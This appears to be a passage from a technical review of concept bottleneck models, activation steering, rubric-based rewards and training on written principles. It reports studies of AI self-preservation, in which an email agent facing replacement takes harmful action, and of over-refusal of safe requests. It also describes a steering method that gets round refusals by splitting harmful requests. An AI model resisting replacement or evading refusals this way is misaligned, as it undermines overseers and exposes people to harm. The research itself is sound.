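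A concept's value can also contain information about other concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this inter-concept leakage, to distinguish it from leakage about the answer. For example, a network might partly base its value for "beard" on whether the person is bald.

A model can have low measured leakage without using its concepts properly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated how much more information the predicted concepts carried about the answer than the true ones did. The excess was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.098 for a type that represents each concept with a list of numbers. An energy-based type scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

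### Random concepts

A more drastic test gives the concept layer random weights and never trains it, so each "concept" is a meaningless mixture of the network's internal measurements. Suppose there are two measurements, z₁ and z₂, and two random concepts, a = z₁ + 2z₂ and b = 3z₁ − z₂. Then (a + 2b)/7 equals z₁ and (3a − b)/7 equals z₂, so the final layer can recover everything the network measured.

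Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the network has d measurements and the bottleneck has k random concepts, a linear final layer can approximate any linear classifier of the measurements. The upper bound on its expected squared error is proportional to 1 − k/d, so it is zero when k equals d. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that fewer random concepts may be enough, because a network's measurements tend to vary together. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, several bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size.

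High accuracy is therefore no evidence that someone has taught a model a concept. More convincing evidence would be that the concept's values match human labels on the images where the model will be used, that applying the true rule to those values gives good answers, and that correcting the values improves the model's predictions.

Random concepts have a harder time classifying accurately when each class is limited to a few. This table shows the accuracy that Srivastava and colleagues found with an average of five concepts per class, using CLIP's image network. LaBo is another method that uses CLIP scores.

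| Concepts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68% | 30% | 18% | 25% |
| LaBo | 79% | 45% | 24% | 42% |
| Label-free | 84% | 57% | 53% | 31% |
| VLG-CBM | 89% | 66% | 60% | 60% |

But with a different image network for the birds, random concepts reached 69%, compared with 54% for the label-free method and 76% for VLG-CBM. That network had probably already learned to tell the species apart, so a few random mixtures of its measurements contained most of the information the final layer needed.

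### Remedies and what they cost

Limiting the number of concepts also makes explanations reflect a model's decisions more accurately. Many methods show users only the five most important concepts for a class. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all the others from the final layer, this changed 49% of the label-free method's decisions and 81% of LaBo's, but only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's, which they had trained with a limit of five. On birds, this limit gave 60% accuracy with CLIP's network, compared with an average of 66% over limits from five to 30. With the other network, it barely reduced accuracy. However, the limit doesn't guarantee that the concepts have the right meaning. The Grounding DINO model that scored only 4% under the true rule was a VLG-CBM.

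Rounding each value to 0 or 1 removes small differences, such as that between 0.95 and 0.85, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that even random yes/no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information. Eight such concepts have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code. Independent training is another option, since f never learns from hidden differences in g's output. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, its error rate was 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for joint training.

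Reducing leakage may not have to lower accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises information in the concepts that comes from the image but doesn't help with the answer. On three image benchmarks, this penalty greatly reduced leakage and raised accuracy.

Some researchers would rather make leakage harmless than remove it. If the named concepts don't fully determine the answer, a strict bottleneck loses accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* therefore accepts leakage as long as corrections still work, and proposes training the model to predict well after a person has corrected every concept.

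In practice, people correct only a few concepts. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such partial corrections on models with a side channel for information that the named concepts lacked. After the proposed training, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the random correction orders tested, the average loss at some point rose above its level before any corrections. One likely cause is that a correction changes the concept but not the side channel, so the final layer receives a combination that was rare in training.

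They added a second penalty,

L_mono = E[max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)],

where E is an average over examples and randomly chosen corrections. This reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4%. The average size of the worst increase in loss was small to begin with and fell by 93%. Accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 77.9% for a model with neither kind of extra training, although the concept predictions became slightly less accurate. Harm was more common when the list of concepts left out more of what determined the species, so choosing better concepts should also help.

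### Reward models and policies

A reward model for a language model can have a concept bottleneck too. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes one that scores each answer on ten concepts, including correctness, verbosity and safety. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, and a second network sets the weights for each prompt. A developer can see, for example, that one answer beat another because it scored higher on correctness.

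Leakage could undermine this. If longer answers get higher values for "helpfulness", the model can reward length even when the weight on verbosity is zero.

Labelling ten concepts for every pair of answers takes a lot of work, so Laguna and colleagues compared ways of choosing which labels to request. Choosing them by expected information improved concept accuracy faster than choosing at random, but preference accuracy was about the same with every method. GPT-4o provided all the concept labels, so the experiment did not measure human effort. The main results also don't include a reward model trained on preferences alone, so they don't show whether the concepts improved the reward.

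Some robots and game-playing agents also use concept bottlenecks. *ConceptTree* (2026) predicts concepts from a robot's camera images, and a decision tree then uses them to pick the robot's next skill. People can check or change each concept separately. *Prism* (2026) found that adding a bottleneck to a Go agent did not measurably weaken it. The paper compared the agent with similar ones without concepts, but not with one trained on human preferences.

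*Prism* also replaced the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever a particular concept was active. For a concept known only as C16, which was active in 15.4% of positions, this reduced the agent's win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%. Random moves in so many positions would hurt almost any player, so the drop is weak evidence about what C16 means. *Prism* also overrode the concept and checked whether the agent's move changed, which is a better test of whether the concept affects the decision.

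Most concept-based policies need someone to list the concepts in advance, and a list for one environment may not suit another. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates part of this work by selecting the concepts that matter most for the agent's decisions. This improved performance both when agents worked alone and when they worked with people. *CDE* (2025) gets its concept labels from a vision-language model but treats them as noisy training signals, so that the agent doesn't have to act directly on the model's mistakes.

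## Steering a language model by examples or by a definition

To correct a concept bottleneck model, a person changes a value that its developers trained it to compute. An ordinary language model has no such value for "polite", but its activations (the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text) often contain a direction that works similarly. Adding a multiple of this direction, called a steering vector, to the activations makes the output more polite, and subtracting it makes the output ruder. Developers build the vector from examples of polite and impolite text. A person can also steer the model with a description of politeness, most simply by putting it in the prompt.

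### From examples to a vector

The most common recipe is the difference of means, which Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, apply as follows:

1. Collect a set P of texts that express the concept and a set N of texts that don't.
2. Run the model on each text and average its activations at one layer over all the tokens (words or pieces of words). Call the result for text j hⱼ.
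3. Average these results within each set and subtract one average from the other:

v = (1/|P|) Σ_{j∈P} hⱼ − (1/|N|) Σ_{j∈N} hⱼ.

4. When the model processes a new prompt, replace its activations h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the steering strength.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose there are only two. Two polite texts have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two impolite texts have activations (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (3, 1). If a new text has activations (2, 4), adding the vector at a strength of 0.5 moves them to (3.5, 4.5). A strength of 2 moves them to (8, 6), well beyond either polite example.

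Now suppose the first number tracks politeness and the second tracks formality. The polite examples happened to be slightly more formal, so the vector adds one unit of formality for every three of politeness. This is the same kind of spurious correlation that causes errors in reward functions and classifiers. A person could remove it by choosing polite and impolite texts that are equally formal, but they would have to think of formality first.

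### Starting from a description

Prompting needs a description of the concept but no examples of it. The model can use the description because its developers have already trained it to follow instructions in general. Another model often expands the description first. In *AxBench*, a widely used test of steering methods, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model) turns each concept into a short set of instructions. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) followed the same procedure and got prompts averaging 93 tokens.

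A language model can also generate the examples for a steering vector from a description. Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this in 2025 for "persona vectors", which represent character traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic". Taimeskhanov and colleagues generate their examples in the same way. They instruct Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to write 500 texts that express a trait and 500 that express its opposite, or else let the model they want to steer write 500 texts from an empty prompt. Each text is labeled by the instruction that produced it, so nobody has to read the texts. But if Gemma gets the trait wrong, all 500 examples may contain the same mistake.

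One way to check such a vector is to look at the words it makes more likely when applied at a very high strength. For "joy", Taimeskhanov and colleagues found "happiness" and "laughter". For "lying", the list included "thieves" and "truth", which suggests that the vector partly represents the topic of lying rather than the act.

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, replace the examples with definitions. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary and learn its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the input:

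1. GPT-5 writes several definitions of the concept, for example 20 paragraphs that mention "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact) 102 times.
2. The program replaces every mention with the new token.
3. It adjusts the token's embedding, and nothing else in the model, to make the text of the definitions as probable as possible.
4. A person uses the token in a prompt like any other word, as in "Do not generate" followed by the token.

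The embedding could memorise the exact wording of a single definition, but to fit several different ones it has to represent what they have in common.

Sastre and Rosá tested the token on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with 1,000 factual questions and no reference material.

| Instruction | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% |
| Avoid the concept token | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% |
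| Avoid "hallucinations" | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% |
| Avoid "hallucinations", with all the definitions in the prompt | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% |
| Produce the concept token | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% |

Telling the model to avoid the token reduced hallucinations, but mainly because the model answered fewer questions. Of the answers it gave, 45% were correct, compared with 47% without any instruction. The ordinary word worked about as well as the token, probably because Llama had already learned the word's meaning. The model may be unable to predict which of its answers will be wrong, a problem that a better definition of hallucination can't fix.

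The token was more useful for recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a learner's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the mistake. It shifted the model's behavior in the intended direction, and the model followed other instructions, such as asking a follow-up question, better than when all the definitions were in the prompt.

The last approach is to train the model from the start to accept concepts through a separate input. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with Mancelle-3B, a model of about three billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They used it to label each stretch of training text with the features it contained. Filtering and merging the features left 844 groups, each with a written description. Mancelle-3B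 learned to predict text from the preceding words and these labels.

To steer the model, a person writes one sentence, and a program compares it with the 844 descriptions. The control signals from this comparison alone had an average similarity of only 0.03 to signals built from labelled examples of the same concepts, where 1 would be a perfect match. Castillo and colleagues therefore trained a correction on labelled examples of other concepts, which raised the similarity to 0.41.

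Even this partial match was enough to steer the model well. In one set of tests with 50 concepts, the reported figures imply a concept score of about 1.2 out of 2 for signals from a sentence and 1.3 for signals from examples. A sentence can do nearly as well as 144 examples once someone has trained the correction.

The routes differ in where the labelled examples come from:

| Route | What the person supplies | Labelled examples of the concept |
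|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Texts with and without the concept | Needed for every concept |
| Prompt | A description | None |
| Persona vector | A description of a trait | Another model writes them |
| Concept token | The concept to define | None, but another model writes the definitions |
| Mancelle-3B | One sentence | None for a new concept, but the designers needed them for other concepts |

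### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts. The concepts are short descriptions of features that a sparse autoencoder found in Gemma 2, a family of Google models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini generated 144 training examples, some expressing the concept and some not. The steered model then had to include the concept in its answers to ordinary, unrelated requests.

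GPT-4o-mini also rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it expressed the concept (C), whether it followed the original instruction (I) and whether it was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any of the three ratings is zero. An answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. Fluent text that mentions the concept but ignores the request scores nothing.

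The table shows average scores with steering at the model's 20th layer.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to the activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA (trained additions to the weights) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

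Prompting was the best steering method on both models, with a much larger lead on the bigger one. The difference of means steered poorly, even though it was among the best methods for detecting concepts in text. A direction that separates two sets of texts may therefore not work well for steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection matters for studying how models represent concepts, but a user who just wants polite text has no reason to give up the advantage this training gives prompting.

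A model wrote all the examples in AxBench, so the benchmark doesn't measure human effort. If people had to write 144 examples for every concept, the case for a one-sentence prompt would be even stronger.

### Newer results on the same test

Later work has narrowed some of these gaps. Jørgensen and Hansen chose sparse autoencoder features by how well they matched the tags people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA had in the original test, though not as well as prompting. But they kept only the best-matching pairs of features and tags and chose a separate steering strength for each, so their result concerns concepts that have a good feature.

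Better tuning also helps. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.641 in the original test, and 0.867 for another kind of trained adapter, called a shift adapter. Both new scores are higher than the original score for prompting, but the comparison is only rough because the experiments split the examples differently.

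In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) report a clearer win over prompting. They trained small additions to a model's attention layers, which relate each word to the others, using preference comparisons in which the preferred answer expressed a given concept. The comparisons came from AxBench's larger collections of concepts. They then tested the model on concepts that were not in its training data. MetaSteer beat prompting on all six models tested, with combined scores of 1.51 against 1.05 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.59 against 1.53 on Qwen3-4B. On the Gemma model, its ratings for expressing the concept and for fluency were much higher, but its rating for following the instruction fell from 1.77 to 1.47.

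These scores are not comparable with the original AxBench scores. AxBench calculates the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer and then averages the results, whereas the combined scores that Jafari and colleagues report match the harmonic mean of the three average ratings. For example, if one answer gets 2 on all three ratings and another gets 0 for the concept and 2 on the other two, AxBench's method gives 1, the average of 2 and 0. The average ratings are 1, 2 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.5. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the two scores for prompting on Gemma 2 2B, which are 0.731 in AxBench and 1.05 in Jafari and colleagues' paper.

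Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about steering. They compared 23 methods on AxBench's concepts and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests. No method that edits activations expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. The methods included HyperSteer and FLAS, two networks that produce an intervention directly from a description. They did not include MetaSteer, which changes the model's weights, so these findings don't contradict the MetaSteer result.

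The ranking also depends on the minimum writing quality a test requires. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) counted only results that met a minimum rating for fluency and instruction following. When that minimum rose above 1.2, the methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most. Different methods also fell below the minimum on different concepts, so a high minimum leaves fewer concepts on which to compare them all.

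Later text in the same prompt can undo steering by prompting, a weakness that AxBench doesn't test. Castillo and colleagues used an automated attack that added text to each request to remove the concept from the answer. Prompted versions of Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B kept 26% and 19% of their original concept scores. Mancelle-3B kept 92% with control signals built from examples and 88% with signals from a sentence, because the request can't change its control signal directly. Attacks that wrote directly into the model's internals weakened Mancelle-3B's steering about as much as they weakened other methods.

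This robustness came with drawbacks. Mancelle-3B answered 35% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 57% for Qwen2.5-3B. Most of that gap is probably due to Qwen's far larger training set, because Pythia-2.8B, a more comparable model, scored 39%. Labelling the training text also takes a lot of computing. Castillo and colleagues estimate that it would take about half as much as the training itself if they didn't reuse the same text several times.

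### Choosing the strength

The strength α has a large effect on all of this, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out why in a simplified setting. They assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that the language model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

Suppose a model is choosing among three words, with probabilities proportional to exp(3) for "the", exp(1 + α) for "thanks" and exp(−1 + 2α) for "please". Steering towards politeness then has these effects:

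| Strength | "the" | "thanks" | "please" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 87% |

Although "thanks" is a polite word, its probability rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, because "please" is more closely linked to the steering vector and eventually displaces it. The theory predicts this pattern for most tokens. It also predicts that words unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones, which leaves a useful range of strengths where the concept is prominent and the vocabulary is still varied.

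Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small strengths, the increase in its prediction loss is approximately

½α² Σⱼ πⱼ Varⱼ(M).

Here πⱼ is how often context j occurs, M measures how strongly each token is associated with the concept, and the variance is over the possible next tokens. In the three-word example, the values of M are 0, 1 and 2, and the variance at zero strength is about 0.16. A strength of 0.1 therefore adds only about 0.0008 to the loss, but a strength of 0.2 adds four times as much.

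At very large strengths, αv outweighs everything else in the activations, so the model's output stops depending on the prompt and a few words dominate. Experiments on eleven language models mostly confirmed these patterns. The concept usually became more frequent as the strength increased, but in some cases the model produced strings of punctuation instead.

The best strength also depends on the text. A polite draft needs less steering than a rude one, but a fixed α pushes both equally. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, calculate the strength from the activations themselves:

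α = c·[h, 1],

where c is a learned list of weights and the 1 allows for a constant. In the earlier example, weights of (−0.5, 0, 2) would give a strength of 1.5 when the politeness number is 1 and zero when it is 4. Across 11 tasks and four models, this method beat a fixed strength in nearly every case. It could even make one part of an answer more positive and another part more negative.

The method takes more data than a description does. Hsu and colleagues used 50 to 200 labelled prompts per task to find the direction and another 10 prompts with full answers to learn the strength. For five of the 11 tasks, an OpenAI model wrote those answers.

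### Concepts that steer unreliably

Steering works poorly for some concepts at any strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied steering in Llama 2 7B using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering worked more reliably when the differences between matching examples pointed in similar directions.

In the example with the vector (3, 1), suppose the first polite text is paired with the first impolite one and the second with the second. The pairs differ by (2, −1) and (4, 3), and the cosines of the angles between these differences and the vector are 0.71 and 0.95. Pairs that differed by (−2, 5) and (8, −3) would produce the same vector, but the cosines would be −0.06 and 0.78. For texts like the first of these pairs, the vector is nearly perpendicular to the actual difference between polite and impolite.

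Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the vector separated the positive and negative examples well. Changing the style of the prompts used to build a vector changed its direction, but not how well it worked on average. Braun concludes that steering fails when no single direction represents the behaviour well.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, that each concept does have a fixed direction but the directions overlap. A model with d activations can have at most d directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more concepts than that, changing one has to affect others. Whether this helps or hinders the target concept depends on the mixture of concepts in the text. Gao and colleagues argue that one can estimate in advance how large this effect will be, but not whether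 it will help, so even a well-aligned vector will sometimes fail. Their experiments with 100 concepts found the geometry the theory predicts.

If Braun is right, more flexible methods should make steering more reliable, but if overlap is the main cause, some uncertainty will remain even with a better vector. MetaSteer gives some support to Braun's explanation. Jafari and colleagues compared its effects with those of ordinary steering vectors for 150 concepts and found close agreement for broad changes, such as switching to another language or output format. Agreement was weaker for concepts that require different changes in different places, such as how an argument is framed. However, disagreement with one vector doesn't rule out a better one.

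Steering sometimes fails because the vector was extracted from the wrong tokens or layers. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) found that small changes to the tokens and layers used made hundreds of concepts steerable that had seemed impossible to steer. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't be steered towards a concept.

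*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) distinguishes concepts that are missing from a layer from those that are present but that a linear direction can't bring out in the output. Ordinary steering vectors had no effect on the second kind. Vectors for continents worked well, raising the probability of the intended answer by 0.77 on one model, while vectors for whether a number is odd or even typically raised it by less than 0.01. Tests on a small model also predicted fairly well which concepts could be steered on a larger one, so developers can screen concepts with less compute.

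Developers can also check the steering while the model is writing. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that steering outcomes varied with the method, model, prompt, concept and strength. It therefore introduced a program trained to predict from the first few tokens whether an answer would turn out well, so developers can change the settings without waiting for the full text.

### Side effects and shared judges

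A steering vector can change traits other than the one it targets. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, stronger expression of a concept generally came with more side effects, although trained interventions balanced the two better than interventions computed by averaging activations. Vectors built from English examples often still produced the concept when the researchers gave instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant to the request.

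Steering can also have side effects on safety. Jafari and colleagues split harmful requests into a harmless instruction and a risky concept, then steered models towards the concept. In some cases the models complied more readily than before. Scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and truthfulness changed little, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

Measurements of all these effects depend on the judge. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples and the steering prompts, and also rated the results. If it treats "please" as necessary for politeness, it will write examples with "please" and then give high ratings to a model that has learned to use the word constantly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also had one model, Gemma 3 12B, write the examples and judge the output, though they tried other judges too.

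Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the examples and kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Prompting still had the best balance of effects, so its lead in AxBench probably doesn't come only from using the same model in both roles. But two language models can still misinterpret a concept in the same way, since they are trained on much of the same text. Sastre and Rosá checked their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against human labels for 100 answers and found close agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). However, their judge could compare each response with a reference answer. There is no such reference for "polite", so a high score may mean only that the output fits how the judge interprets the word, which may differ from what the user means.

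## Training language models on written criteria

A prompt or a steering vector affects a model only while it is applied. Developers can instead use a written definition of the intended behavior in training, so that the model behaves that way without either one. They write the definition as *criteria*, which are statements about an answer that a second model, the *grader*, can check. A list of criteria for a task is called a *rubric*.

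### From a sentence to a reward

Training on a rubric usually works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. The grader gives each answer a score gᵢ for each criterion i, usually 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.
3. A program combines the scores into a reward, r = Σ wᵢgᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i. Many systems also divide by the total weight.
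4. Reinforcement learning makes answers with high rewards more probable.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives this weighted sum as the standard form. It is the same formula used for the robot with the mug, with written criteria in place of distance and tilt.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about returning a broken mug. The shop has three criteria: the answer gives the correct deadline for returns (weight 3), apologises (weight 2) and stays under 80 words (weight 2). Answer A gives the correct deadline in a long message with no apology, so its reward is 3. Answer B is short and apologetic but gets the deadline wrong, so its reward is 4, and training favours answers like B. If the shop raises the weight on the deadline from 3 to 5, answer A's reward rises to 5 and B's stays at 4, so training favours answers like A, even though the grader's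 judgements haven't changed.

### Which human labels the criteria replaced

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used 16 written principles to train an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless. The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests, following a randomly chosen principle each time, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. A language model then compared pairs of answers, again using randomly chosen principles. Its 182,831 comparisons replaced human labels for harmlessness. The researchers kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and people had written 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The reward came from a model trained on both sets of comparisons rather than from a weighted sum.

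Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant to be more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison somewhat favoured the new assistant, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that engaged with the request over evasive ones. The people who labelled the older training data had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. Written principles make this kind of change easier, because developers can edit a sentence instead of collecting the labels again.

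*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) kept the human preference labels but restricted what a reward model could learn from them. A language model, instead of people, scored each answer on 13 attributes, such as factuality, readability and being too long. A program then found the weights for these scores that best predicted people's choices in up to 20,000 comparisons.

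With so few weights to learn, two attribute-based reward models trained on separate halves of the data agreed with each other much more than two ordinary reward models did. Go and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, and had Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compare the pick with a random answer. On one dataset, Claude 2 preferred the pick 74% of the time with attributes and 59% with an ordinary reward model based on the same network. On the other dataset, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference within the margin of error. Because the judge was a language model, these results don't establish what people would prefer.

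Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided an OpenAI policy on unsafe requests into yes/no statements, such as whether the answer contains a short apology or judgmental language. The total reward was

R_total = R_rm + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness and φᵢ is mostly the grader's probability that statement i is true. To set the weights, a model wrote four answers to each prompt whose correct order followed from the policy, for example a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and an unsafe answer. A program then chose weights that put the answers in that order.

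The rules replaced human comparisons about safety. Human demonstrations and comparisons about helpfulness remained, and the researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's prompts. In a blind evaluation, members of the team judged the results:

| Training data | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
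| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness and written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The model trained with rules was slightly less safe than the one trained on human labels, but it needlessly refused far fewer requests. Someone who cares much more about unsafe answers than about refusals might still choose the model trained on human labels. That model was cautious partly because its labels included too few cases where a refusal ranked low. After the first training run, it refused every safe request in the test, and the team had to correct the data. When Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 answers, the model trained on them did slightly worse than the rule-trained model on both measures.

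### Rubrics compared with scores, preferences and example answers

These early methods applied the same principles or attributes to many requests, while more recent ones often use a separate rubric for each. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench, a set of conversations with criteria written by physicians. They tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

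| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score from a grader | 23.9% |
| Overall score from a grader that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics from a language model, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics from physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics from a language model, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Access to a reference answer accounts for much of the improvement. A grader that was given a reference answer and assigned overall scores did almost as well as a grader using a rubric written without one. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which probably favours models trained on them. But rubric training also helped on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where the best rubric method scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on a grader's overall scores.

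None of these alternatives used human preferences, but *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared rubrics with reward models trained on preferences. A language model wrote checklists for 130,000 requests, without human labels, and training on them improved a small Qwen model on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, which tests requests with several constraints, checklists raised the share of answers that met every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%, while Skywork, a leading reward model, lowered it to 69.5%. On AlpacaEval, which covers ordinary requests, Skywork raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 33.5% to 44.8%, compared with 36.2% for checklists. Checklists therefore seem most useful when a request states specific requirements.

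Skywork also predicted which answer people had preferred more accurately, scoring 90% on difficult chat questions compared with 81% for checklists. A training signal can therefore agree less often with human preferences and still be better for teaching some skills.

Expert-written rubrics can work with a small number of prompts. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each, and held out 81 of the prompts for validation. After training, the number of perfect scores on the validation prompts rose from 21 to 30. Style and format improved most, while some factual criteria remained unmet.

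The strongest evidence against rubrics comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practising lawyers assessed answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had prompted a model to write each answer at one of three quality levels. Some 1,530 preference comparisons recovered the intended order far better than 1,539 rubric scores (average rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.15) and took less than half the time. The difference was smaller for individual judgements, with 67% of preferences matching the intended order compared with 54% for rubrics. The pattern was the same when language models replaced the lawyers.

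The study suggests that a rubric can miss much of what experts recognise when they compare two documents, although it didn't train a model on either kind of judgement and its definition of quality depended on the prompts. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) combines the two kinds of input by using human preferences to train a model that writes rubrics. Rubrics specific to each query predicted held-out preferences better than general rubrics defined by people.

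### Explaining reasons or showing behaviour

Written principles can also be used as training text instead of as a reward, which may make examples less ambiguous. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by training two copies of a small language model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both copies then learned from identical examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

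They then applied the method to a test in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this by harmful means. The documents explained why a model should accept being replaced, and the examples were simple conversations with no email or tools. Training on both reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% for another. Training on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

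Models that had read the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to get similar results. However, the documents contained 41 million tokens, and one model did about as well without them when it had enough examples that included reasoning.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar difference at Anthropic. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave reduced misbehaviour in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice worked equally well with a tenth as much text, even though they were much less like the tests.

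The most important step in preparing the advice data was having a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without this step, the rate was 19%. But rewriting can improve an answer in many ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

A more controlled experiment supports the general finding but complicates the explanation. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a model on mathematics answers that ended with a boxed result, then asked it other kinds of questions. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training answer also stated that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But an irrelevant sentence saying that the question belonged to a larger set also raised it, to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why. The relevant sentence also states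 a rule without giving a reason for it.

Their experiment on animal welfare is closer to teaching reasons. They compared answers that explicitly expressed concern for animals with versions that gave ordinary practical reasons for the same recommendations. Models trained on the first kind expressed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts and still answered coding questions normally.

De la Fuente and Conmy also found that training on reasoning from some other models lowered scores on GPQA, and that in Li and colleagues' setting, harmless later training could erase the intended behaviour. Mixing the model's own answers to unrelated requests into the training data from the start recovered most of the lost score and made the behaviour more durable.

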